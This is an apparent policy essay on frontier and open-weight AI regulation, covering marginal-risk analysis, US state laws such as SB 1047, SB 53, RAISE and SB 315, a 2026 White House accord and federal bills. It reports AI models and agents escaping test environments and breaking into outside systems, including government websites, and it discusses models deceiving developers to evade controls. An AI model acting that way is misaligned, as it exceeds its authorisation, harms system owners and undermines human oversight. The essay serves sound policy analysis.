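"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" sets out a six-step framework for assessing marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add to what people can already do without them. A model that explains how to make a poison, for example, adds little if a library book explains it just as well. The analyst names the threat, describes how much of the harm already occurs, lists the existing defences, gathers evidence that open models add to the harm, assesses how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions behind the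 answer. When the paper applied this framework to existing studies, it found too little research to judge the marginal risk of open models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, so its findings do not show that the risk is low.

The evidence on hacking has improved a lot since then. Without GLM-5.3, a criminal who wanted similar help would have had to get past a closed model's safeguards, steal its weights or use something weaker. The Firefox experiment shows that the open model can do real damage cheaply. CAISI had found GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, significantly less capable at hacking than the best closed American models, which suggests that judgements about marginal risk can quickly go out of date.

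It is less clear whether much harm has followed. In early October, more than a month after GLM-5.3 came out, Lambert wrote that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had leaked in April. He expected incidents to accelerate, but not to reach a completely new level of danger. "Black October", a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks, then strained emergency response teams. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but was "nervous about it", and gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability. He also pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack.

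The October wave is hard to interpret because public reports don't show how many of the attacks used open models, and because more disclosures are partly good news, since defenders disclose flaws so that people can repair them. The 2024 conclusion is out of date on open models' capabilities, though still partly accurate about their effects so far.

Biology deserves more caution. SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind leading closed models on biological tasks as well. Defence, whose ease is the fifth step of the framework, also looks much harder in biology, because a software company can ship a fix in days, while a new vaccine takes months at best and then has to reach billions of people.

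The framework also has a moving baseline, because each release becomes part of the existing risk against which people judge the next one. If five open models in a row each raise expected harm by 10%, the total rises by 61% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61), even though each passed as a small addition. A regulator could avoid this problem by measuring each release against the risk at a fixed date. But the moving baseline is the right one for estimating how much harm withholding the next model would prevent. Once GLM-5.3 is on thousands of hard drives, withholding an equally capable American model prevents very little.

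### How Chinese leadership divides the other orientations

When open-source developers opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, the best-known open-weight models came from Meta. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) reports that Chinese models overtook American ones in cumulative downloads by August 2025 and led by more than 400 million in March 2026. Chinese models also account for about 60% of open-weight use in research papers that rely on a single model family.

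Advocates of competition disagree about how to respond to Chinese open models, much as they do about chip sales to China. Some want to keep Americans from using them. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) relays a report that officials had considered procurement restrictions, security warnings and a trade blacklist for several Chinese laboratories. Others want American models to win the market for open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation that would promote American models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The first approach would deprive American start-ups of cheap models, while the second would put more capable weights into circulation.

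Chinese leadership in open models weakens the most obvious precautionary remedy, a domestic ban, because it wouldn't bind Z.ai. Some precautionary advocates still want a ban, while others would tolerate American open models with better safeguards. Advocates of coordination can treat the problem as a reason to talk to Beijing, but China would want something in return for giving up its lead. Advocates of the democratic orientation may like that no American company controls GLM, but a downloaded model has nobody in charge whom voters can remove or victims can easily sue. Chinese developers must also follow Beijing's content rules, although users can retrain a model to change some of its answers.

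Open-weight release lets capacity advocates test models without permission, but only once everyone else has them. Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026) reported that the White House told AI companies on 4 August that it would not safety-test these models. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that it was preparing to include them in its voluntary framework after all. Exempting open models would protect small developers from delay, but testing before release matters most for these models because nobody can withdraw them afterwards.

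### A safe harbour, subsidies or limits on release

Leading American laboratories have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would protect them from lawsuits when they cooperate against security threats. These threats include distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model to imitate the answers of a better one. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes that companies claiming this protection be required to release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are occasional and impossible to plan around.

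The schedule would be difficult to set. If companies released weights a year after the original model, developers who wanted the best open model would still choose Kimi, which was about three months behind in December. Releasing them after three months would undercut the companies' own sales, and they might decide that the legal protection wasn't worth it. Precautionary critics could add that cooperation on safety is valuable in itself, so it seems odd to make companies publish weights in exchange. The institute answers that the evaluation comes first, and that independent tests have already found Chinese models easier to hijack and jailbreak.

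Hedlin proposes instead that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American laboratories that deliver open models meeting set standards of performance and safety. Some agencies would also prefer these models when they buy AI, and closed laboratories could sell open laboratories the right to distil their models. He expects American researchers to develop safeguards that are harder to remove and to share them with China, as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. He also thinks the American and Chinese governments would find common rules easier to accept if both had frontier open models to regulate.

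A safer American model does nothing about the copies of GLM-5.3 already in circulation, and a criminal will choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards. Hedlin's plan works best if Chinese developers adopt the new methods, or if so many users switch that unsafe models lose their funding. It could also backfire, because if the safeguards turned out to be removable, public money would have made dangerous skills more widely available.

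People who would restrict release argue that a government can reverse a mistaken delay but cannot recover a model's weights once they are out. They could ask for a ban above some capability threshold, a licence, or a delay while defenders make repairs. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of any advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

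Hedlin calls a ban on open-weight models a big mistake because it would leave the rest of the world to Chinese developers. This objection is strong against a permanent American ban but weaker against a short delay, which could still give defenders a few useful months when no foreign equivalent exists. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can work only "at the right chokepoints", which probably means chips and computing services more than files that anyone can copy. Washington debated a ban during the summer and decided against it, according to Mozilla.

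### Whether closed laboratories gain from safety rules

Closed laboratories have a commercial interest in this debate. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that the big American companies are warning about risk just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial edge. In July, when OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) observed that their valuations depended on frontier AI staying scarce. Requiring a licence that only companies with their own servers and monitoring staff could obtain would remove the closed laboratories' cheapest competitors. Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3, which found a rival's product unsafe and Anthropic's own much safer, is a clear example of this conflict of interest.

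The conflict of interest is real, but it doesn't make the study wrong. AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI don't sell models, and their tests also show that open models have become good at hacking. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders. The conflict is a stronger reason to doubt a proposed remedy than a measurement, because the same evidence could justify a licence, a short delay or more money for repairs, and companies with closed models would profit mainly from the licence.

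Supporters of openness have commercial interests too. Nvidia publishes open models partly because people who use them buy its chips. Lambert counts this among the motives for openness, since a company can gain by lowering the price of other products its customers need to use with its own. Moonshot and Z.ai win users from American companies by giving away their model weights.

One way to test each side's sincerity is to propose a rule that requires it to give something up. A closed laboratory that worries only about safety should be willing to publish an older model once independent evaluators find that it adds little risk, and an open developer should be willing to wait for that evaluation before publishing if it cares about the public.

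## From California's vetoed bill to the state frontier laws

Between 2024 and 2026, American states arrived at rules for frontier developers that most sides in these arguments could accept. Legislators wrote them after seeing California's governor veto a much stricter bill.

### What SB 1047 would have required

California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), written by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, covered any model that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million of computing to train. It also covered models made by retraining a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and more than $10 million of computing. Training GPT-4 took about a fifth of 10²⁶ FLOP, so the bill mostly concerned the next generation of models.

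Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, write a safety protocol and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not have released the model, or used it internally except to train and test it.

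The bill would also have required each developer to undergo an independent audit every year, have a senior executive sign a statement of compliance, and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. It would have required cloud companies to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved changes to the compute thresholds, and a consortium would have designed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

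The attorney general could have sued for damages or a court order. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the state could also have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $500 million of compute, the limits would have been $50 million and $150 million.

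### Who supported and opposed it

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk supported SB 1047 on precautionary grounds. An analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047* (2024), opens with a warning from current and former employees of frontier companies that people might lose control of autonomous AI. Anthropic asked for changes to the bill, got some of them, and then said its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

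OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Some of their arguments reflected the competitive orientation. OpenAI said that the federal government should set rules about national security and that a state law could drive companies out of California.

Supporters of open models objected more specifically to the duty to take reasonable care. Unlike the shutdown duty, which covered only copies the developer controlled, it extended to versions that other people had retrained, unless the retraining was extensive enough to create a new covered model. A company that published its weights would have had to judge in advance what strangers might turn the model into. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that this would hurt universities and open-source developers. People on the precautionary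 side could answer that a company should not publish the weights if it cannot tell whether a modified copy might help kill thousands of people.

Other critics worried that fixed thresholds would go out of date, covering routine work while missing smaller models trained more efficiently (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The bill would have let a state agency change the compute figures from 2027, but the $100 million minimum would have risen only with inflation.

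### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and he rejected the argument that the state had no role. He objected that the bill sorted models by size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". It would also impose strict rules on a large model even for basic tasks, whether or not anyone used it in a risky setting or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems can do.

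Wiener responded that the veto left companies building a powerful technology facing "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Legal Dive reported. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz attacked regulating how AI is used, arguing that if a developer builds an unsafe system, nobody can enforce a rule about what its users may do with it.

Newsom's point about size looked stronger four months later, when DeepSeek released R1, which had taken about one twenty-fifth of the bill's compute threshold to train. But if the bill missed small models, that was a reason to widen it, and it is hard to see how having no law protected anyone from them. Newsom also began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Michigan Public (2024) reported his concern that the requirements could burden those companies in a global race. That concern probably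 mattered at least as much as the thresholds did.

### Three laws from one template

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a study from a group of experts. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the first bill, was one of the group's three leaders and so helped lay the groundwork for the second. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) took no position on any bill. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, the California report treated transparency as the key to better safety research and recommended outside testing.

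Wiener wrote his next bill around disclosure, and this time Anthropic endorsed it. Newsom signed the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) exactly a year after the veto. It keeps the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold and puts most duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It therefore also concentrates on the largest developers, which Newsom had criticised in the vetoed bill. His defenders could fairly say that a badly chosen threshold does less damage when it requires developers to publish documents than when it can keep a product off the market.

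New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that replaced most of its text with California's, and she signed the final version in March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the bill lost independent audits, whistleblower protection and higher fines. The changes gave developers two laws with nearly the same definitions. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that the RAISE Act harmonised with the existing rules at a time when many people feared a patchwork of state laws.

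Illinois used the same template but restored the audits. Its House passed SB 315 110 to 0 and its Senate 52 to 5, according to Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The table lists the terms of SB 53, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

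| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | As in California, for models that someone develops, deploys or operates in New York | As in California |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a transparency report with each new model | As in California | As in California, plus a summary of each audit and a redacted copy |
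| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years, with a fee | Every year, with a fee |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
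| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

### Which concern each provision answers

The published framework must explain how the company decides that a model's abilities could pose a "catastrophic risk", and how it responds. All three laws define this as a risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The precautionary list of qualifying incidents covers a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. Publication addresses the democratic concern, since anyone can read the framework and the attorney general can fine a company that breaks it. Companies could accept this because they write the frameworks themselves, and the biggest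 ones already had them. CSIS observes more generally that the most burdensome proposals failed, while those that mirrored industry practice became law.

Incident reports mainly serve the capacity-based orientation, because officials learn from them what has gone wrong inside companies that the state cannot inspect. Large developers must also send summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries matter if developers keep their most capable models in-house for months before release.

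The definition of an incident is narrow, though. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model, this clause would not require the developer to tell the state until someone was hurt. Under SB 1047, a theft would have counted as soon as it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The current definition also excludes many episodes like the intrusions into government websites by OpenAI's agents. If no one is hurt, the developer must report such behaviour only if the model deceived the developer to get around controls and materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

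Whistleblower protection addresses both democratic and capacity concerns, since a state with few AI engineers of its own depends on people inside the companies to report problems. California's law forbids retaliation, and a company that punishes a whistleblower must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. But it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 1047 would have protected every employee, along with contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on those risks. An engineer on another team who discovers a problem must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

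Illinois's audits come closest to what both precautionary and capacity advocates wanted. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes them as a step from transparency to verification. The auditor must have experience with frontier safety experts and get access to unredacted material. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. These rules address part of the conflict of interest that rating agencies had before 2008, but the developer still chooses its auditor and can choose another the next year. The audit also checks only whether the company met the law's requirements and followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year.

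The revenue threshold is meant to protect start-ups and universities, as both competitive and open advocates wanted. But a laboratory that had raised billions from investors and sold nothing would also escape most of the duties, however capable its models. It would still have to report critical incidents and publish basic facts about each release.

SB 53 also revived CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster. This provision serves the open orientation most directly, because researchers without a company's budget could use the cluster. It might let a university study large models without asking a developer for access. But the law creates only a 14-member group to report on the cluster's design, and even that depends on the legislature providing money.

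Competitive concerns about conflicting rules shaped the less visible clauses. California and New York may let a company meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard. Illinois goes further and would accept federal compliance in place of its whole act, but only if the federal rules require equivalent audits. All three states chose the same compute and revenue thresholds. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thinks the three laws look intentionally coordinated.

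### What each side gave up

Precautionary advocates gave up the most. These laws don't let a state block a release, however dangerous the model. None of the later bills that CSIS examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York has the shutdown requirement. Penalties no longer grow with the size of the model. The largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, which even the smallest company subject to it, with $500 million in yearly revenue, earns in about 18 hours. Fines for several violations could add up, but a week's delay to an important product would probably still cost more.

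People who put competition first wanted the federal government to set policy, but they had to accept binding state duties, which Congress could still override. In return, the companies got predictable rules and kept control over their own safety standards.

Advocates of the democratic orientation got published documents, but incident reports stay confidential, and the attorney general cannot seek the damages that SB 1047 would have allowed. Victims can still sue under ordinary law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate proposal, would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms if they published safety documents and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. SB 315 contains no such shield. California and Illinois both barred their own cities from regulating the same risks, though they object to Congress preempting state laws.

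California dropped the proposed Board of Frontier Models, a setback for the capacity-based orientation. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definitions each year, and the legislature can ignore them. New York did better on capacity, as it is creating an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. Fees from large developers will give the office a steadier income than CAISI has, though writing rules about reports takes different skills from testing a model.

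Supporters of open models conceded the least. Large companies that publish weights must assess the risks and disclose the results, like other large developers, but they no longer face a duty of care for copies that other people modify. Supporters of the coordination-based orientation had little at stake in a state bill, but they did lose the checks on cloud customers. Those checks would have recorded who was renting enough computing power for a frontier training run, which inspectors under a future treaty would want to know.

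### The first year of SB 53

Anthropic published its framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made the first public accusation of a violation in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. It said OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company had rated "high" for hacking ability. The group argued that this rating triggered extra safeguards against the model acting outside human control, and that OpenAI had not applied them.

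OpenAI said it had complied. It interpreted the wording as requiring the safeguards only if a model with those hacking skills could also work autonomously for long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

Outsiders could not have made this accusation without a published framework to compare with the release. But the argument was about the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI, not the state, had written.

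From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report yearly on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. Both yearly reports will be anonymized and aggregated. If there have been only two or three incidents, the public may learn little more than how many there were.

### Whether disclosure is enough

Critics object that transparency alone does not prevent harm. A company can publish an accurate account of a serious danger, release the model the same day and still comply fully with SB 53. The California Legislature came close to admitting this in the law's findings, where it wrote that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", which SB 1047 would have made a legal duty.

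The penalties may encourage companies to be vague. A company that promises to stop training when a model passes a particular test can be fined if it continues, but it is almost impossible to prove that a company broke a promise to "consider appropriate measures". The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex suggests how this could happen. New York's requirement that companies describe "in detail" how they handle each risk helps somewhat. All three laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a vague promise isn't necessarily false.

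The reply is that stronger rules need to be based on a record of what companies do. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the belief behind SB 53 that disclosure can create the information later AI policy will need. A legislator who wants to set a national capability threshold can now compare the ones companies have chosen, and a court deciding whether a developer was careless can look at what its competitors do. There is already some evidence for this. Illinois could order an audit of compliance with safety frameworks because the template required companies to write them. A federal draft also closely follows the three state laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

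Disclosure has also sometimes changed behaviour directly. In 1986 Congress began requiring American factories to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they released, and made the figures public. Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999, partly because companies changed how they estimated them. Factories reported in pounds, so a local newspaper could rank them. Safety frameworks are long documents in which each company defines its own thresholds, so comparing them takes an expert a week, and this makes it much harder to shame a company publicly. Illinois's auditors could reduce this problem by using common methods, but their first reports will not arrive before 2028, and a frontier company may release several generations of models by then.

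## The White House accord and the three federal bills

State frontier laws mostly require companies to describe their precautions. In the summer of 2026, several of those companies disclosed that their models had entered outside computer systems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from a test environment and entered such systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents. President Trump responded with a voluntary accord, and members of Congress wrote bills that would let the government block a model.

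### What six companies signed

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which consists of one page of text and one page of signatures. The six leaders were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which also train large models, did not sign.

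Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including its hacking, biological and chemical abilities, and keep it from entering systems it should not.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
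4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Large banks organise their financial controls in much the same way. If the layers failed independently, they would be very reliable together. Four layers that each missed 30% of serious problems would all miss the same one only 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%, of the time. But the upper layers depend heavily on what the first one records. Suppose the company's monitoring leaves no trace of 10% of problems. The share that gets past everyone is then

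0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3⁴ ≈ 10.7%,

and hiring a better auditor cannot bring it below 10%.

The auditor also checks the controls, which is different from testing the model. The German firm TÜV Rheinland certified the quality controls of the French breast implant maker PIP for years while PIP filled implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland inspected the paperwork and the production system, and PIP hid the silicone before visits.

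The board committee addresses a different failure, in which employees find a problem and their bosses ignore it. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A committee that hears directly from the safety team lets such warnings reach the board even when executives dismiss them. It would probably work less well at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors.

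### Why nobody can enforce it

Trump compared the accord to a constitution and called it "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. A president cannot impose new obligations on companies by signing a document with them. That takes an act of Congress, or a regulation from an agency that Congress has authorized to issue one. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into "laws or regulations". Until then, a company that skips a layer breaks its promise but faces no penalty.

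A broken promise can have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission has punished companies for breaking their own privacy policies, on the grounds that this deceived customers, and shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them. But these cases depend on what the company told people, so a company could avoid them by promising less.

Moral promises also depend on the people who made them. Nvidia announced Huang's resignation six weeks after he signed.

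Hashim and colleagues report that the White House SI ("super intelligence") Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. This adds a deadline to the third layer but still no legal duty. Companies have good reason to comply anyway, because in June the administration used an export-control directive to make Anthropic withdraw two models. But a developer could meet the deadline by hiring an inexperienced auditor at the last minute and then giving it little access.

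### How a competitive administration came to favour oversight

In early June the White House was sceptical of imposing strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Its aim had not changed by September, when Trump vowed on the day of the accord not to "stifle" the technology. According to Basu, Trump increasingly sees American dominance in AI as central to his legacy.

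The summer's incidents had changed what that aim required. OpenAI's agents had entered government websites, and a model meant to strengthen the country undermines that purpose if it breaks into American agencies. The administration also wants allies to build on American chips and models, and they may hesitate to buy them if the models escape from tests. Huang made this commercial argument at the signing, saying, "Safety is how trust is earned."

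Congress gave the president another reason for the accord. Two weeks earlier, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) had described a draft by Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block releases and preempt state laws. With the midterms five weeks away, the accord let the president show that he was acting on AI safety without accepting the draft's new legal duties. David Sacks, his AI adviser, said companies were now "accepting responsibility". Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

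In practice, the administration has gone further than the accord. Hashim and colleagues write that a law requiring approval before each release would in effect formalise its current approach. Informal control suits an administration that puts competition first, because officials can delay one model and speed up the next without changing a rule. Companies benefit less, because they have no published standard to meet and no clear right of appeal. Voters benefit even less, because the accord's reports go to a company's board and the company does not have to publish them.

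### From the June draft to the December bills

Thirteen days before the signing, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and a coalition of other organisations told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments were not enough because they "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026). The groups, which included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, asked for binding safety standards written by government, mandatory independent evaluations before internal and external use, and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

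Bills that came close to this appeared within three months, but the first had started out quite differently. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that would have overridden some state laws for three years, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the draft would also have had CAISI license private "independent verification organizations" to audit large developers' compliance with transparency rules.

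In July, the frontier provisions became a separate bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would set heavier duties for larger developers and replace a patchwork of rules with uniform national standards. Obernolte presented it partly as a way to keep the United States "the global leader in AI".

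By December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act so that it would not preempt stronger state laws. Opponents of preemption could now support the bill, but Obernolte, her Republican partner, had not signed on to the new version, though the two were still talking. The Democratic victory in November probably made this trade-off better for her than it would have been in July.

On 2 December, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released draft text of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Maloy is a Republican from Utah, which makes it the only bipartisan bill of the three. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

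| | Accord | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December | Signed | Revised bill | Introduced bill | Discussion draft |
| Who checks | Company staff and an outside auditor | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Who can stop a model | Only the company | The government | The government, by refusing approval | The Commerce Secretary |
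| Main requirement | Four layers of checks | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, for internal and external use |
| Stronger state laws | Unaffected | Remain | Remain | Remain |
| Orientations it mainly serves | Competitive | Capacity-based, democratic | Precautionary | Precautionary, capacity-based, democratic |

### Blocking a model or licensing it

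FRONTIER would let the government block a dangerous model, while MONITOR would require approval before release. The difference matters most when officials are unsure or busy, because inaction would allow a release under FRONTIER but prevent it under MONITOR. American drug law switched from a blocking power to required approval in 1962, after the thalidomide case.

A licence therefore puts the burden of proof on the developer, as precautionary advocates want. But MONITOR's regulator would rely on tests by private bodies, and would need enough expertise of its own to recognise a poor test. FRONTIER has the same weakness. It also lacks binding standards, so a company could not know in advance what would get its model blocked, and might persuade a court that a decision to block it was arbitrary.

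SAFE has the strongest testing scheme of the three bills, but it could turn out to be the weakest unless Congress pays for it, because the government would do the testing. Putting ten evaluators in each of six companies would take 60 people, probably more than CAISI's whole staff. At just under $200,000 each, roughly the federal pay cap, their salaries alone would come to about $12 million a year, and CAISI's budget is $10 million to $15 million.

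SAFE also requires testing before a company uses a model internally. MONITOR's approval applies at release, and by then a model may have spent months writing code and running experiments for its developer. Recursive self-improvement would happen during internal use, and a model can break out of a company's test environment before release. The original House *FRONTIER Act* at least stated its purpose as oversight of both "development and deployment".

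These bills would give most of their power to the Commerce Department, which is run by a political appointee. The department also promotes American exports, and its Secretary could hesitate to block a leading company's product or be tempted to punish a company that had annoyed the president. SAFE's sponsors promise "due process", but how well that would protect developers depends largely on whether they could challenge an order quickly in court. Even so, a statute that defines when the government may act is easier to challenge than an informal request.

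Companies have not been consistent about how much power to give the government. In October, six weeks before Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block models, Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might even make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent.

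### Liability for what a model does by itself

SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Suppose an AI agent assigned to compare insurance prices instead breaks into a hospital's database. The main federal hacking law covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and here no person intended it. The hospital could sue the developer for negligence, but would have to prove carelessness using records that the developer holds. A specific liability rule could close this gap, and it would give companies a reason to prevent intrusions too small for any regulator to pursue.

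The rule would help less with the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. It also covers harm to third parties, so a customer whose files the agent deleted would presumably have to rely on the contract. SAFE adds civil penalties for companies that break its rules, according to Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

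### A limit on how fast capability grows

SAFE's most unusual power would let CAISI make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them. Hashim and colleagues call SAFE the first bill to deal directly with pacing and recursive self-improvement. Amodei's November principles would require a wait between model generations, whereas SAFE would let the regulator choose what to limit.

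Inputs are easier to count, but limits on them go out of date. If a company's compute grows by a factor a each year, and better methods multiply what it gets from each chip by b, its effective compute grows by

a × b.

Advocates of a treaty against superintelligence cite a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, a company that only doubled its compute would have six times as much effective compute after a year. To hold the growth in effective compute to a doubling, it would have to cut its compute by a third every year. If AI researchers raised the yearly efficiency gain to tenfold, it would have to cut its compute by four-fifths every year.

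A bound on capabilities avoids this problem because it measures results. But it needs a score that stays meaningful as models improve, and a company can't tell how much better a model is until it trains it, so the regulator would have to test models partway through training or forbid the use of a finished one. Companies would also choose their own limits. Unless CAISI can reject limits that are too loose, this could repeat the main weakness of the state laws, which let companies write their own frameworks.

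CAISI could also require companies to maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI research. Even a small amount of required human work would slow things down considerably. If people must still do a share h of the original work, and AI does the rest s times faster, the whole process speeds up by

1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s).

If AI works 100 times faster and people do 10% of the work, research goes about nine times faster. If people do only 1%, it goes about 50 times faster. CAISI could therefore set the pace fairly precisely by choosing h, provided people really checked the work. An engineer who approved every proposal without reading it would satisfy a careless inspector but wouldn't slow the research.

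### Light-touch and open-weight objections

Advocates of light-touch regulation think this is far too much government. Londono, writing for the Cato Institute, calls the new Congress's plans "heavy-handed" and wants a law that addresses the core concerns without sacrificing innovation. Their best argument is about officials' incentives. A regulator who approves a model that later causes a disaster will probably lose her job, but nobody blames her for a medical discovery that came two years late, because nobody knows about it, so she will delay too much. Economists have made this complaint about drug approval for decades, and it applies more strongly to MONITOR, where nothing happens without approval, than to FRONTIER.

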